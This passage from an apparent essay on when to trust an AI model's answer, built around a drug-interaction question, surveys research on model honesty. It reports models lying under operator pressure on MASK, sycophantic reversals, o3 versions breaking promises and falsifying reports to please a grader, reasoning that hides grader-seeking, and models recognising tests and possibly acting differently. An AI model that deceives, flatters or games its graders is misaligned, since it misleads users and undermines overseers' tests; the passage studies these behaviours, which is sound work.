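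The third kind of evidence comes from choices that depend on the fact. Ren and colleagues point out that if a model takes Paris to be the capital of France, it should send a traveller to Paris when she asks the way to the capital. If an assistant says that two medicines don't interact but schedules them twelve hours apart, the schedule is a reason to doubt the statement. People judge one another in much the same way, and the method works even for a source with no inner life.

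### Claims that give way in conversation

This evidence is useful only if what the model takes to be true is reasonably stable. Sokol and colleagues picked five claims that a model should hold firmly if it holds any: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that astronauts landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested 16 models, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each model began by rejecting the opposite claim. The researchers then gave it a series of prepared challenges that contained no evidence about the claim itself. In some, they appealed to friendship and trust. In others, they argued that a model merely repeats its training data and so cannot know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised how it argued.

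Every model gave way on some path. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns, often when the user made agreement a condition of friendship. Some of the newer models resisted that pressure but gave way to sceptical arguments about their own knowledge.

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way even if it lapsed in only one of five runs of the conversation, and they treated suspending judgement about the Earth's shape the same as saying the Earth is flat. They don't report how often each happened, and they didn't try the same conversations on people. They did notice that none of the models responded as people often do to a clever sceptic, by admitting that they can't answer the argument but still believing that 2 + 2 = 4.

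This means that "what the model takes to be true" has to refer to a particular setting. An assistant's answer in a fresh conversation is good evidence of what it would say in another fresh conversation, but weaker evidence of what it represents as true after twenty turns of argument. The study doesn't show that models take nothing to be true. A model might say that the Earth is flat to accommodate a user and still plan a flight as if it were round, and the study can't distinguish that from a real change in what the model takes to be true. A test of sincerity should therefore compare answers given under different pressure, keeping everything else as similar as possible.

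### The MASK test

Ren and colleagues designed MASK to make this comparison. (The name stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge".) It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a simple proposition with a known answer, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a realistic situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as drafting a press statement. The situation must not offer new "evidence", because that might change what the model takes to be true.
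2. Separately, the tester asks about the same proposition neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, the tester adds two related questions. A model that answers inconsistently counts as having no belief.
3. A second model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the reply under pressure with the neutral one. If they differ, the reply counts as a lie. An evasive reply does not, and neither does any reply from a model with no belief on the matter.

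When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

Some of the situations resemble the woman's. Scale Labs reports that in 27% of the 500 unpublished examples behind its public ranking, *MASK*, the operator's instructions privately give the model a fact but encourage it to tell the user something else. A pharmacy chain could do the same with a medicine it wanted to sell. These cases don't require neutral questioning, because the fact is in the instructions.

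Ren and colleagues tested 30 models under pressure to lie. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These rates don't show how often the models lie in everyday use. Many of the other replies were evasive rather than honest, and none of the leading models they charted gave an explicitly honest reply in more than 46% of cases. The usual MASK score is the share of replies that are not lies, so a model can improve it by avoiding the question.

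Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). This suggests that honesty is not just a by-product of knowledge.

Many later models do much better, though not all. Scale Labs gives Claude Sonnet 4 a score of 95.3% when it reasons before answering, but gives a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 53%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model, a model built for programming. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an April 2026 Anthropic report, lists scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

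Scores can also fall from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for its other models since Mythos Preview. The model wrote that the Moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids when an operator's instructions steered it toward such claims. Its reasoning described the claim as false but the request as "low-harm". This is closer to fiction than to lying if everyone involved knows the conspiracy theory is made up, but a reader who can't see the operator's instructions may not know that.

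MASK also misses some deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that MASK checks only one proposition per example, although models often lie about something else in the same reply. A reviewing model frequently found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. The paper accepts that this matters less for comparing models, which was MASK's original purpose, than for deciding whether a particular reply is deceptive. MASK does not count omissions either, so an assistant that mentions one interaction and leaves out a worse one has not lied by this measure.

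A good MASK score doesn't show that a model would be bad at deceiving people, either. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with their success as impostors in a social deception game. GPT-5 scored high on honesty and still won about as often as the average model. A model could have little tendency to lie under pressure and still be skilled at getting away with lies.

### Telling the user what she wants to hear

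Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user appears to want to hear. The woman may encourage it without meaning to by asking, "These are fine together, aren't they?"

One of the largest recent studies of sycophancy tested how models judge users' personal conduct. A Stanford team published it in *Science* in March 2026, and Lee (2026) describes it in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, an article for a Korean website. The team gave 11 models real requests for advice. People approved of what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models approved, on average, 49 percentage points more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 stories from an internet forum whose members had mostly judged the writer to be in the wrong. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also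 trusted that model more, which suggests that users are poor at detecting sycophancy by how trustworthy a source seems to them.

Models also give up correct factual answers. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London. The researchers objected to correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, most of them at the first objection. The report doesn't give a result for each model. Illingworth ran 27 similar conversations with three popular assistants, and one of them, ChatGPT, stopped correcting false claims from a user who posed as a scientist.

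Developers have made some progress in reducing sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than the model it replaced, and the company's automated audit found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic than earlier models. But Mythos 5.1 did worse on MASK, so resisting a user's wishes and resisting an operator's instructions seem to be at least partly separate tendencies.

The calculation for the mountain guide shows what sycophancy costs a hearer. The guide affirmed 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and his word raised a probability of 30% to 79%. Suppose an assistant does equally well on neutral questions, but when the user makes clear which answer she hopes for, it affirms that answer in 95% of the cases where it is true and 60% of those where it is false. Its agreement is then worth much less:

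P(p | S) = (0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 0.40

The assistant's agreement raises the probability that the user is right from 30% to only about 40%, even though the assistant affirms a larger share of the true claims than the guide did. Its disagreement is strong evidence that she is wrong. It contradicts her in only 5% of the cases where she is right and in 40% of those where she is wrong, so a contradiction lowers the probability from 30% to about 5%.

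Giving in to a user is insincere only if the model still represents the original answer as true. If the objection has changed what the model takes to be true, the fault is closer to gullibility. Both faults affect the user's calculation in the same way, but a developer would have to treat them differently.

### Siding with the grader

Sokol and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to training, in which people who rated answers tended to prefer agreeable ones. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its automatic grader rewards and produce it. This reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves exactly as its developers intended whenever the grader rewards what they intended.

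In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. They trained one copy of the model on these, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style the grader prefers in its training documents, the model is being guided by what it believes the grader wants. Describing the grader in a prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have recognised the test.

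The documents needed to contrast the grader's preferences with somebody else's. If they had described only a style the grader liked, a model that cared about users might have adopted it on the assumption that users would like it too. The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

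They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run without safety training. On questions of programming style, the later versions sided with the grader more. They showed no comparable rise when the conflict in the documents was between users and the company's leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everybody.

The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found it needed the tool to finish. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the work and the company's leadership wanted honesty, while others had learned the reverse.

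| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. A tester who saw only those results would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

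The experiment shows that training on scores can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks the scorer wants. It doesn't show that any assistant on the market behaves like this, because the versions tested never had the safety training that developers give to public assistants, and the researchers had planted the beliefs artificially. The researchers also can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents affected the results.

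A source trained on people's ratings is open to the same problem. Getting an answer right is usually the way to please raters who can check it, but as Højmark and colleagues point out, the answer only has to look right to please raters who can't. A model that learned to please raters might therefore be accurate about common medicines, where raters can look up the answer, but merely plausible about rare ones. Dharmakīrti's objection that people can fake the outward signs of honesty would apply to such a model, and its training would have selected for those signs.

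### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it gives the actual reasons for the answer. Faithful reasoning is sometimes surprisingly explicit about deception. One version of o3 wrote "This is explicit deception" before breaking its promise, and Mythos 5.1 noted in its reasoning that the claims it was about to make were false.

But the reasoning often leaves things out. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model must have acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. They also cite a monitor of internal activations that found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even in episodes where its text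 never mentioned one.

An admission of deception in a model's reasoning is strong evidence that the model is deceiving, since it has little to gain by inventing one. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence of sincerity, and it may become weaker still as models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at this. Users also may not see the full reasoning.

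### Asking the model to own up

Another approach is to ask the model afterwards whether it lied. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using a follow-up question meant to release it from any role it had been playing. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. The labels were imperfect, so some of the mismatches may be labeling errors. In others, the model probably stayed in its role and kept defending the lie.

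A developer could go further and train a model to report its own misconduct. The natural design scores the report separately from the task, so that a model that cheats and admits it loses nothing by the admission. But the developer can reward only reports that someone can verify, so a reward-seeking model could learn to confess what it expects the grader to discover and keep quiet about the rest. Højmark and colleagues mention some support for this worry from earlier work, in which training models not to scheme carried over to new situations much less well when the models were more aware of their graders.

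Models have improved at reporting on their own programming work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic figures showing that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries of its work were dishonest, a rate that has since fallen to 4.6%. But these summaries are unusually easy to check, because a reader can compare them with the program itself.

### Probes as lie detectors

A probe could in principle detect a lie that leaves no sign in the text. To build one, researchers need correctly labelled examples of a model lying and being honest, and getting the labels right is the main difficulty. If MASK labels a reply honest because it checked the wrong proposition, a probe that correctly detects the lie will appear to be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers using a second model to supply the labels. That model would then score 100%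 by definition, so comparing the probe with it couldn't show whether the probe was better.

There is good evidence that models have internal states connected with honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) pushed the activations of Llama-3.3-70B in a direction associated with honest replies as it wrote, which raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. This is better evidence than a correlation found by a probe, because changing the internal state changed the behaviour. But the gains were largest where the model knew the fact or had just read it, and more modest in less familiar situations, such as those involving statistics. A probe could have the same limitation, working well on lies about the Moon landing but missing one about a drug interaction.

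A probe can also miss an error that an assistant learned in training. The assistant might not internally represent the answer as false, and then even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

### Does sincerity matter once reliability is known?

The woman with the medicines wants to know whether they interact. If she knew how often the assistant affirms true claims and false claims of this kind, she could put those rates into Bayes' rule without considering whether the assistant is sincere. Lackey's creationist teacher and a thermometer are good sources, though neither is sincere. On this view, sincerity gives a hearer no further reason to believe an answer, though it matters morally and may matter to whoever has to repair the source.

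This argument is correct if she has the right figures, but a tester can measure them only on questions with known answers and under the pressures the test happens to include. Suppose two assistants each get 95% of such questions right. The first says what it takes to be true and is wrong only through ignorance. The second has the right information 99% of the time, but on questions where nobody can check the answer, it says whatever suits the company that runs it. If the convenient answer is false for a fifth of those questions, the second assistant will get only about 79% of them right. The first might still do worse on hard questions, but we have no reason to expect its errors to favor the company.

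Sincerity also affects whether an error rate measured on one kind of question applies to another. The sycophantic assistant affirmed 10% of false claims when the user asked neutrally and 60% when she showed which answer she wanted. If the assistant had always said what it took to be true, and the user's hopes had not changed what that was, the two rates would have been the same.

A defender of the first view can reply that this is still about reliability, because "insincere" is just a name for the second assistant's unreliability on questions that nobody can check. That seems right, but sincerity is worth knowing about because it is evidence of reliability where better evidence is missing. Nobody can directly measure a source's reliability on questions with no known answers, but even without knowing the truth, a tester can check whether a model's answers change under pressure.

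It is only partial evidence, though. A sincere assistant can be badly informed, so the woman also needs a reason to think it competent. Researchers test sincerity under observation too, so a model could pass MASK even if it tells the truth only when it thinks someone is grading its honesty.

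## How far does a good test result carry over to the next answer?

Every measure of competence or sincerity comes from questions that somebody has already asked. The woman with the two medicines is asking a new one. To get from "this model scored well" to "this answer is probably right", she has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The model answered nearly all the test questions correctly.
2. The test questions were a fair sample of some larger population of questions.
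3. Her question belongs to that population.
4. The assistant in front of her behaves as the model did in the test.
5. So its answer to her is probably right.

Dignāga reasoned the same way from a trustworthy person's record to their next statement. A test score supplies only the first premise, and any of the next three can be false even if the score is accurate.

### What 300 correct answers show

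Suppose a tester asks an assistant 300 questions and finds no false answers. The assistant may still give false answers at some rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^300, and the tester can work out which p makes that chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model's true error rate were higher than about 1%, it would answer 300 questions without a mistake less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same figure, so 3,000 correct answers in a row would lower the bound to about 0.1%.

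The bound is a cautious limit, not a best guess. If someone began by thinking every error rate equally likely and then saw 300 correct answers, she would put the chance that the next one is false at 1 in 302, or about 0.3%. Both figures assume independent trials. If the tester got her 300 answers by asking 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording never affected the answer, she ran only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

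Rare failures require enormous samples. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of a million. (The chance is about 10%.)

Rare *subjects* cause a similar difficulty, because testers run out of cases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied when a doctor should accept a system's first suggestion for a patient with a rare disease. They estimate that certifying 80% accuracy for just the most confident tenth of suggestions would take about 26,600 cases of ultra-rare disease (affecting fewer than one person in 100,000). Their collection of published patient records had 4,780.

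### Which questions are like hers?

The bound holds only for questions from the population that the tester sampled, and the woman's question belongs to many populations at once. Suppose the assistant took a test of 1,000 questions with these results:

| Questions | Number | Wrong | Error rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 3% to 5% |
| About medicines | 200 | 16 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
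| About rare pairs of medicines | 10 | 3 | 30% | 7% to 65% |

If her two medicines are a rare pair, each of the three error rates correctly describes a group that includes her question. Philosophers call the choice among these groups the reference-class problem. The questions in the narrowest group are most like hers, but ten questions are too few to estimate its error rate well. If she keeps narrowing the group, it will eventually contain only her own question, which nobody has tested. Śrīharṣa made much the same complaint about calling a speaker reliable "in that matter."

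Picascia mentions that later Buddhist and Nyāya philosophers answered doubts about a speaker's record, especially in the case of scripture, by linking reliability to omniscience. Omniscience would solve the problem, since an honest speaker who knew everything would make no errors in any group, but language models are far from omniscient.

Language models' error rates differ greatly between groups. Jiang and colleagues gave models the recorded symptoms of real patients. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first diagnosis was right for 48–50% of patients with less rare diseases, but for only 19–22% of those with ultra-rare ones. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 39% to under 5%. A conventional program that compares symptoms with disease profiles fell only from 31% to 26%, which suggests that ultra-rare cases can still be diagnosed from recorded symptoms. The comparison may favor the program, because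 the same curators worked on some of the records and profiles.

The type of question can matter as much as the rarity of the subject. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on what various drugs treat and which conditions rule them out. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. The largest model got 50% right on what a drug treats and 27% on who must avoid it. The smallest got 32% and 22%, so a 28-fold increase in size helped much more with questions about what a drug treats. A user who judged the model by its answers about what her medicine is for would overestimate its reliability on safety.

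Rayeed and colleagues also offer an explanation. Wikipedia mentioned about 20% of the drug uses in their sample but only 10% of the conditions that rule a drug out, while official American drug labels mentioned both about equally often. The researchers can't show that the gap in Wikipedia caused the gap in Qwen's answers, because Qwen's developers have not released its training data. But such an explanation helps with the reference-class problem, because it gives the woman a reason to separate safety questions from other questions about medicines, which she lacks for an arbitrary group such as questions asked on Tuesdays.

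These were small models, and none of the questions was about two drugs together. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, performance generally fell as the number of medicines rose. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, a review, reports that models did well on common interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data. A user asking about a rare interaction between two drugs therefore has reason to expect better than average performance because only two drugs are involved, and worse because the interaction is rare. Neither study gives a rate for that combination.

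Her question belongs to an even narrower group once we know the answer she received. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for serious interactions only. They compared the results with UpToDate, a commercial interaction checker. GPT-5 raised 726 alerts. UpToDate rated only 80 of these as serious and listed no interaction for 349. GPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated as major.

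UpToDate can be wrong too, but these figures suggest that a warning from GPT-5 was usually a false alarm. They provide much less evidence about its reassurances. The woman has been told "no interaction", so she needs to know how often that answer is wrong, and an overall accuracy figure combines warnings and reassurances. The study's headline accuracy, 65.5%, is instead the share of patients (55 of 84) for whom GPT-5 and UpToDate agreed on whether the interaction was "major" or "contraindicated".

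### The examiner's German

A test can also leave out most of its subject. Munsi's learner with 300 words of German passed because the examiner, who knew 3,000, happened to ask only about words the learner knew.

Munsi treats this as a coincidence, but if the 300 words are among the examiner's 3,000 and she picks five of hers at random, the chance that he knows them all is only about 1 in 100,000. She is much more likely to ask the words that come to mind first, such as *Haus* and *Wasser*, which beginners also learn first. Then he is almost certain to pass, and asking more words of the same kind wouldn't reveal how few he knows. After 300 correct answers, she could put an upper bound of 1% on his error rate for everyday words, even though he knows only a tenth of her vocabulary.

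People who write medical tests can easily favor the drug interactions most likely to appear in a model's training text, because they need questions with settled answers, and the interactions with settled answers are mostly those that textbooks discuss. A better method is to begin with a list of drugs. *When helpfulness backfires* describes one such test, in which the testers ranked 550 drugs by how often their names appear in large collections of training text, so that they could include obscure drugs as well as familiar ones.

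### Questions the model has already seen

A weak student can pass an exam if he has seen the questions beforehand. Test questions often end up in a language model's training data because people publish them or take them from public sources. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that uses problems from public software projects. For some of the tasks, leading models from three companies could reproduce the official solution or details of the problem's exact wording.

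The audit also found faults that lowered scores. Of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, at least 59.4% had serious flaws, such as checks that reject correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. A score from it could have been too high because of memorised solutions, too low because of bad checks, or roughly right because the two effects cancelled out.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, estimated how much leaked test questions can raise a model's score. They used results from models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. A model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both, so a lower score on the paraphrases suggests memorisation. Leaked questions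 added about 19 percentage points, while training on legitimate practice material made no detectable difference. If a score of 95% included a gain that large, the model would get only about 76% of new questions right, and its error rate would be nearly five times the 5% measured on the test.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models by their scores on the original questions and then on the paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. These were older open models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so newer ones might differ more. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), however, found that suspicious gains varied between models and warns that similar scores may not be equally credible.

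Even if rankings are stable, they are mainly useful to someone choosing an assistant. The woman already has an answer and needs to know how often such answers are wrong. If every model had memorised the same questions, the ranking would be correct but the measured error rates would all be too low.

### From the test to ordinary use

Most test questions differ from what users ask. An exam might ask which of five conditions rules out a drug, while a user with that condition might ask for help with a plan that includes taking the drug. *When helpfulness backfires* found that models often went along with illogical requests about drugs even when they had the knowledge to recognise the error. Those models would have done well on a test of that knowledge despite this failure.

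Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to close this gap by testing models on real conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then estimated how often the model would misbehave in 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools, and compared the estimates with what happened after release. The 20 categories did not include factual errors as such, but a tester could forecast them by the same method.

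Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

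The forecast was also badly wrong in one case, even though it used real users' questions and the right model. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the software that ran the public service.

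Users also can't be sure they are using the model that somebody tested. Ceylan and colleagues used GPT-5 under the same product name for two weeks, but had no way to confirm that OpenAI hadn't changed the underlying model. They published their results a year later, when people were using newer models. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI's updates to its instructions to the model may be part of the reason. A pharmacy chain that adds its own instructions creates another version, which the model's developer may never have tested. These changes can make an assistant better or worse, but either way the old score describes a different system.

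Long conversations add two further problems. First, errors accumulate. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being false, a user who reads 50 answers has about a 39% chance of meeting at least one falsehood. Second, the error rate may change as the conversation goes on. Sokol and colleagues saw older models abandon plain facts after three to eight turns of pressure. Ceylan and colleagues would not have detected such a change because they started a new conversation for every patient, as testers usually do. A test made of single questions is good evidence about the first reply the woman gets but weaker evidence about the twentieth, especially if she has been arguing with the model.

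### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A source that can tell tests from ordinary use could behave well only when tested. Researchers have measured this ability many times. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

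Ordinary tests seem especially easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9–100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It was much less likely to label conversations as tests when the researchers had cut off and continued them.

A model that has recognised a test may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. Yet the rate at which they mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11% to 2.3%. The developers' *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about a test is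 no evidence that it hasn't noticed one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes of models' internals could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied, though this doesn't show that the models used the difference.

Researchers know much less about whether models behave differently in tests they recognise than about whether they can recognise them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* mentions experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and findings that models often behave more safely when they say they are in a test. But Li and colleagues note that a model might behave *worse* if it realised that its actions in a simulation had no consequences, or might deliberately do badly on a test of ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*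 (2026) compared several ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that they were barely related, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant.

A tester therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as subtracting five points from every score. The risk also depends on what the test measures. A model that recognises a test of drug interactions might take more care, but it can't produce a fact it never learned. It can, however, stop flattering the user when it recognises a test of sycophancy. High scores for knowledge are thus safer from this problem than high scores for honesty, and the best protection for both is a test that resembles ordinary use.

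### When nobody has the answers

All these problems get worse when the testers don't know the answers either. For instance, if nobody has studied two medicines together, nobody can check an assistant's claim that the combination is safe.

Dharmakīrti's four objections apply here too: a speaker's mental qualities are hidden, people can fake signs of those qualities, past reliability may not carry over, and nothing ties a statement to the truth. Researchers have several ways to test models on questions whose answers they can't check, and each method addresses some of these objections.

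A tester can record a model's answers about unstudied pairs today and grade them when the clinical studies come out. The model can't have memorised results that don't exist yet, and it can't answer honestly only on the questions testers can check, because they can't check any of them yet. This largely deals with Dharmakīrti's worry about faking. To save time, a tester can ask an older model about studies published after its training ended.

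The objection that reliability in one situation doesn't guarantee it in another still stands, because the questions researchers settle are not typical of those they leave open. Pharmacologists study the drug pairs they suspect of interacting. Suppose 40% of the pairs they study turn out to interact, compared with 5% of the pairs nobody studies, and an assistant detects 80% of real interactions but also gives a false alarm for 20% of harmless pairs. Its warnings are right 73% of the time among the studied pairs but only 17% of the time among the others, although it is equally good at telling harmful pairs from harmless ones in both groups. Its reassurances are right 86% of the time among the studied pairs and 99% of the time among the others. A tester who knew only the results for studied pairs would therefore overestimate how reliable the assistant's warnings are for the other pairs and underestimate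 how reliable its reassurances are.

Testers can look for contradictions without knowing the correct answers. Suppose they ask an assistant about 100 drug pairs that haven't been studied, first whether each pair is safe to take together and then, in a new conversation, whether a patient should avoid the combination. If its answers contradict each other for 12 pairs, at least 12 of the 200 answers must be false, so the error rate is at least 6%. The test gives no useful upper limit, because the assistant might have been wrong both times about every other pair.

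Dharmakīrti used a consistency check when he required that a scripture's teachings about inaccessible things not contradict one another. Such a check makes faking somewhat harder, since a liar has to keep many answers consistent. MASK applies the same idea to sincerity by comparing answers with and without pressure. But consistency does not supply the missing connection between a statement and its truth, because false statements can be consistent with one another.

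**Checking the parts.** An assistant might say that two medicines are safe together because the second has no effect on the enzyme that breaks down the first. A pharmacologist can check the claim about the enzyme even if nobody has tested the combination. When the checkable parts guarantee the conclusion, as the steps of a mathematical proof do, checking them meets all four objections, because the reader doesn't need to trust the speaker.

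In medical reasoning, true parts rarely guarantee the conclusion. The enzyme claim could be true and the combination still dangerous, perhaps because both medicines slow the heart. Checking that a cited source exists is also not enough, because the answer may go beyond what the source says. When Rayeed and colleagues gave models a passage that named only the broad family of a disease, the models often chose the wrong member of the family. When the parts only support the conclusion, Dharmakīrti's objections about faking and about changing situations apply again, since a model could be reliable on the parts that people check but less reliable on the step that joins them. Checking parts at random makes faking harder, but nobody can check a step that depends on unknown facts.

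One reply to the objection that nobody can observe a speaker's mental qualities is to use probes, which read a model's internal activity. Probes may also help detect faking, because a model that controls its words does not necessarily control its activations, though even a perfect probe can't catch an honest mistake. But researchers can train and test a probe only on statements whose truth or honesty they already know, so they have to assume that it works equally well on unstudied pairs. The objection that past reliability doesn't guarantee reliability elsewhere therefore applies to the probe as well as to the model.

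## What should a person do with an answer she cannot check?

Suppose the woman with the two medicines considers how well the assistant answers questions like hers and estimates a 95% chance that the combination is safe. She still has to decide whether to take both, and a mistake could put her in hospital.

### When to act

Let B be what she gains by acting on a right answer and C what she loses by acting on a wrong one, both compared with not acting. If p is the chance that the answer is right, acting gains her on average

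pB − (1 − p)C

Not acting gains her nothing, so she should act only if this figure is above zero, which means that pB > (1 − p)C. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, or

p > C/(B + C)

If C equals B, she needs only a chance above 0.5. If C is nine times B, she needs a chance above 0.9, and if it is 99 times B, above 0.99. Kalai and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to a model's decision about whether to answer.

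The hard part is working out B. Suppose the second medicine would relieve her symptoms for ten days, each day's relief is worth 1 unit to her, and a dangerous interaction would do her 90 units of harm. The pharmacy opens in the morning, so if she waits and asks the pharmacist, she loses only one day's relief. Acting tonight on a right answer therefore gains her 1 unit, so B is 1. The threshold is then 90/91, or about 98.9%, so 95% is not enough and she should wait. An easy mistake is to count all ten days' relief and set B at 10, which would lower the threshold to 90% and make 95% look good enough.

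If missing a single dose were dangerous, as it might have been for Jayanta's patient, B would be much larger and the threshold lower. The woman is guessing at her figures, but rough guesses may be enough. If the harm would be hundreds of times worse than a bad night, she needs to be more than 99% sure, and few test results could support that much confidence in one answer about a rare combination of medicines.

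### What a check is worth

Suppose she can pay for a check that always reveals the truth. If she would otherwise have acted, the check saves her from a wrong answer, which is worth (1 − p)C on average. If she would otherwise have done nothing, it lets her benefit from a right answer, which is worth pB. The value of the check is the smaller of these two amounts, and she should check if it costs less than that. With B at 1 and C at 9, the figures are:

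| Chance the answer is right | Average gain from acting unchecked | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | 0.5 |
| 80% | −1 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A check is most valuable at the threshold, where she has the least reason to prefer acting or not acting. At 95%, acting is better than doing nothing, but doing an easy check first is better still. So an answer that is good enough to act on when nobody can check it may not be good enough when somebody can. Over the whole ten days, with B at 10 and C at 90, a perfect check is worth 4.5 units to her, and waiting for the pharmacist loses her only about 1.

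Real checks miss things. If the package leaflet lists 80% of dangerous interactions and no false ones, reading it takes two minutes and is worth 80% as much as a perfect check, or 3.6 units. A check that couldn't change her decision is worth nothing, so she gains nothing by asking the assistant "Are you sure?" if she would take the medicines whatever it replied.

### Confident wording and explanations

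People who can't check an answer often judge it by how it reads. A feature of the writing is evidence that the answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

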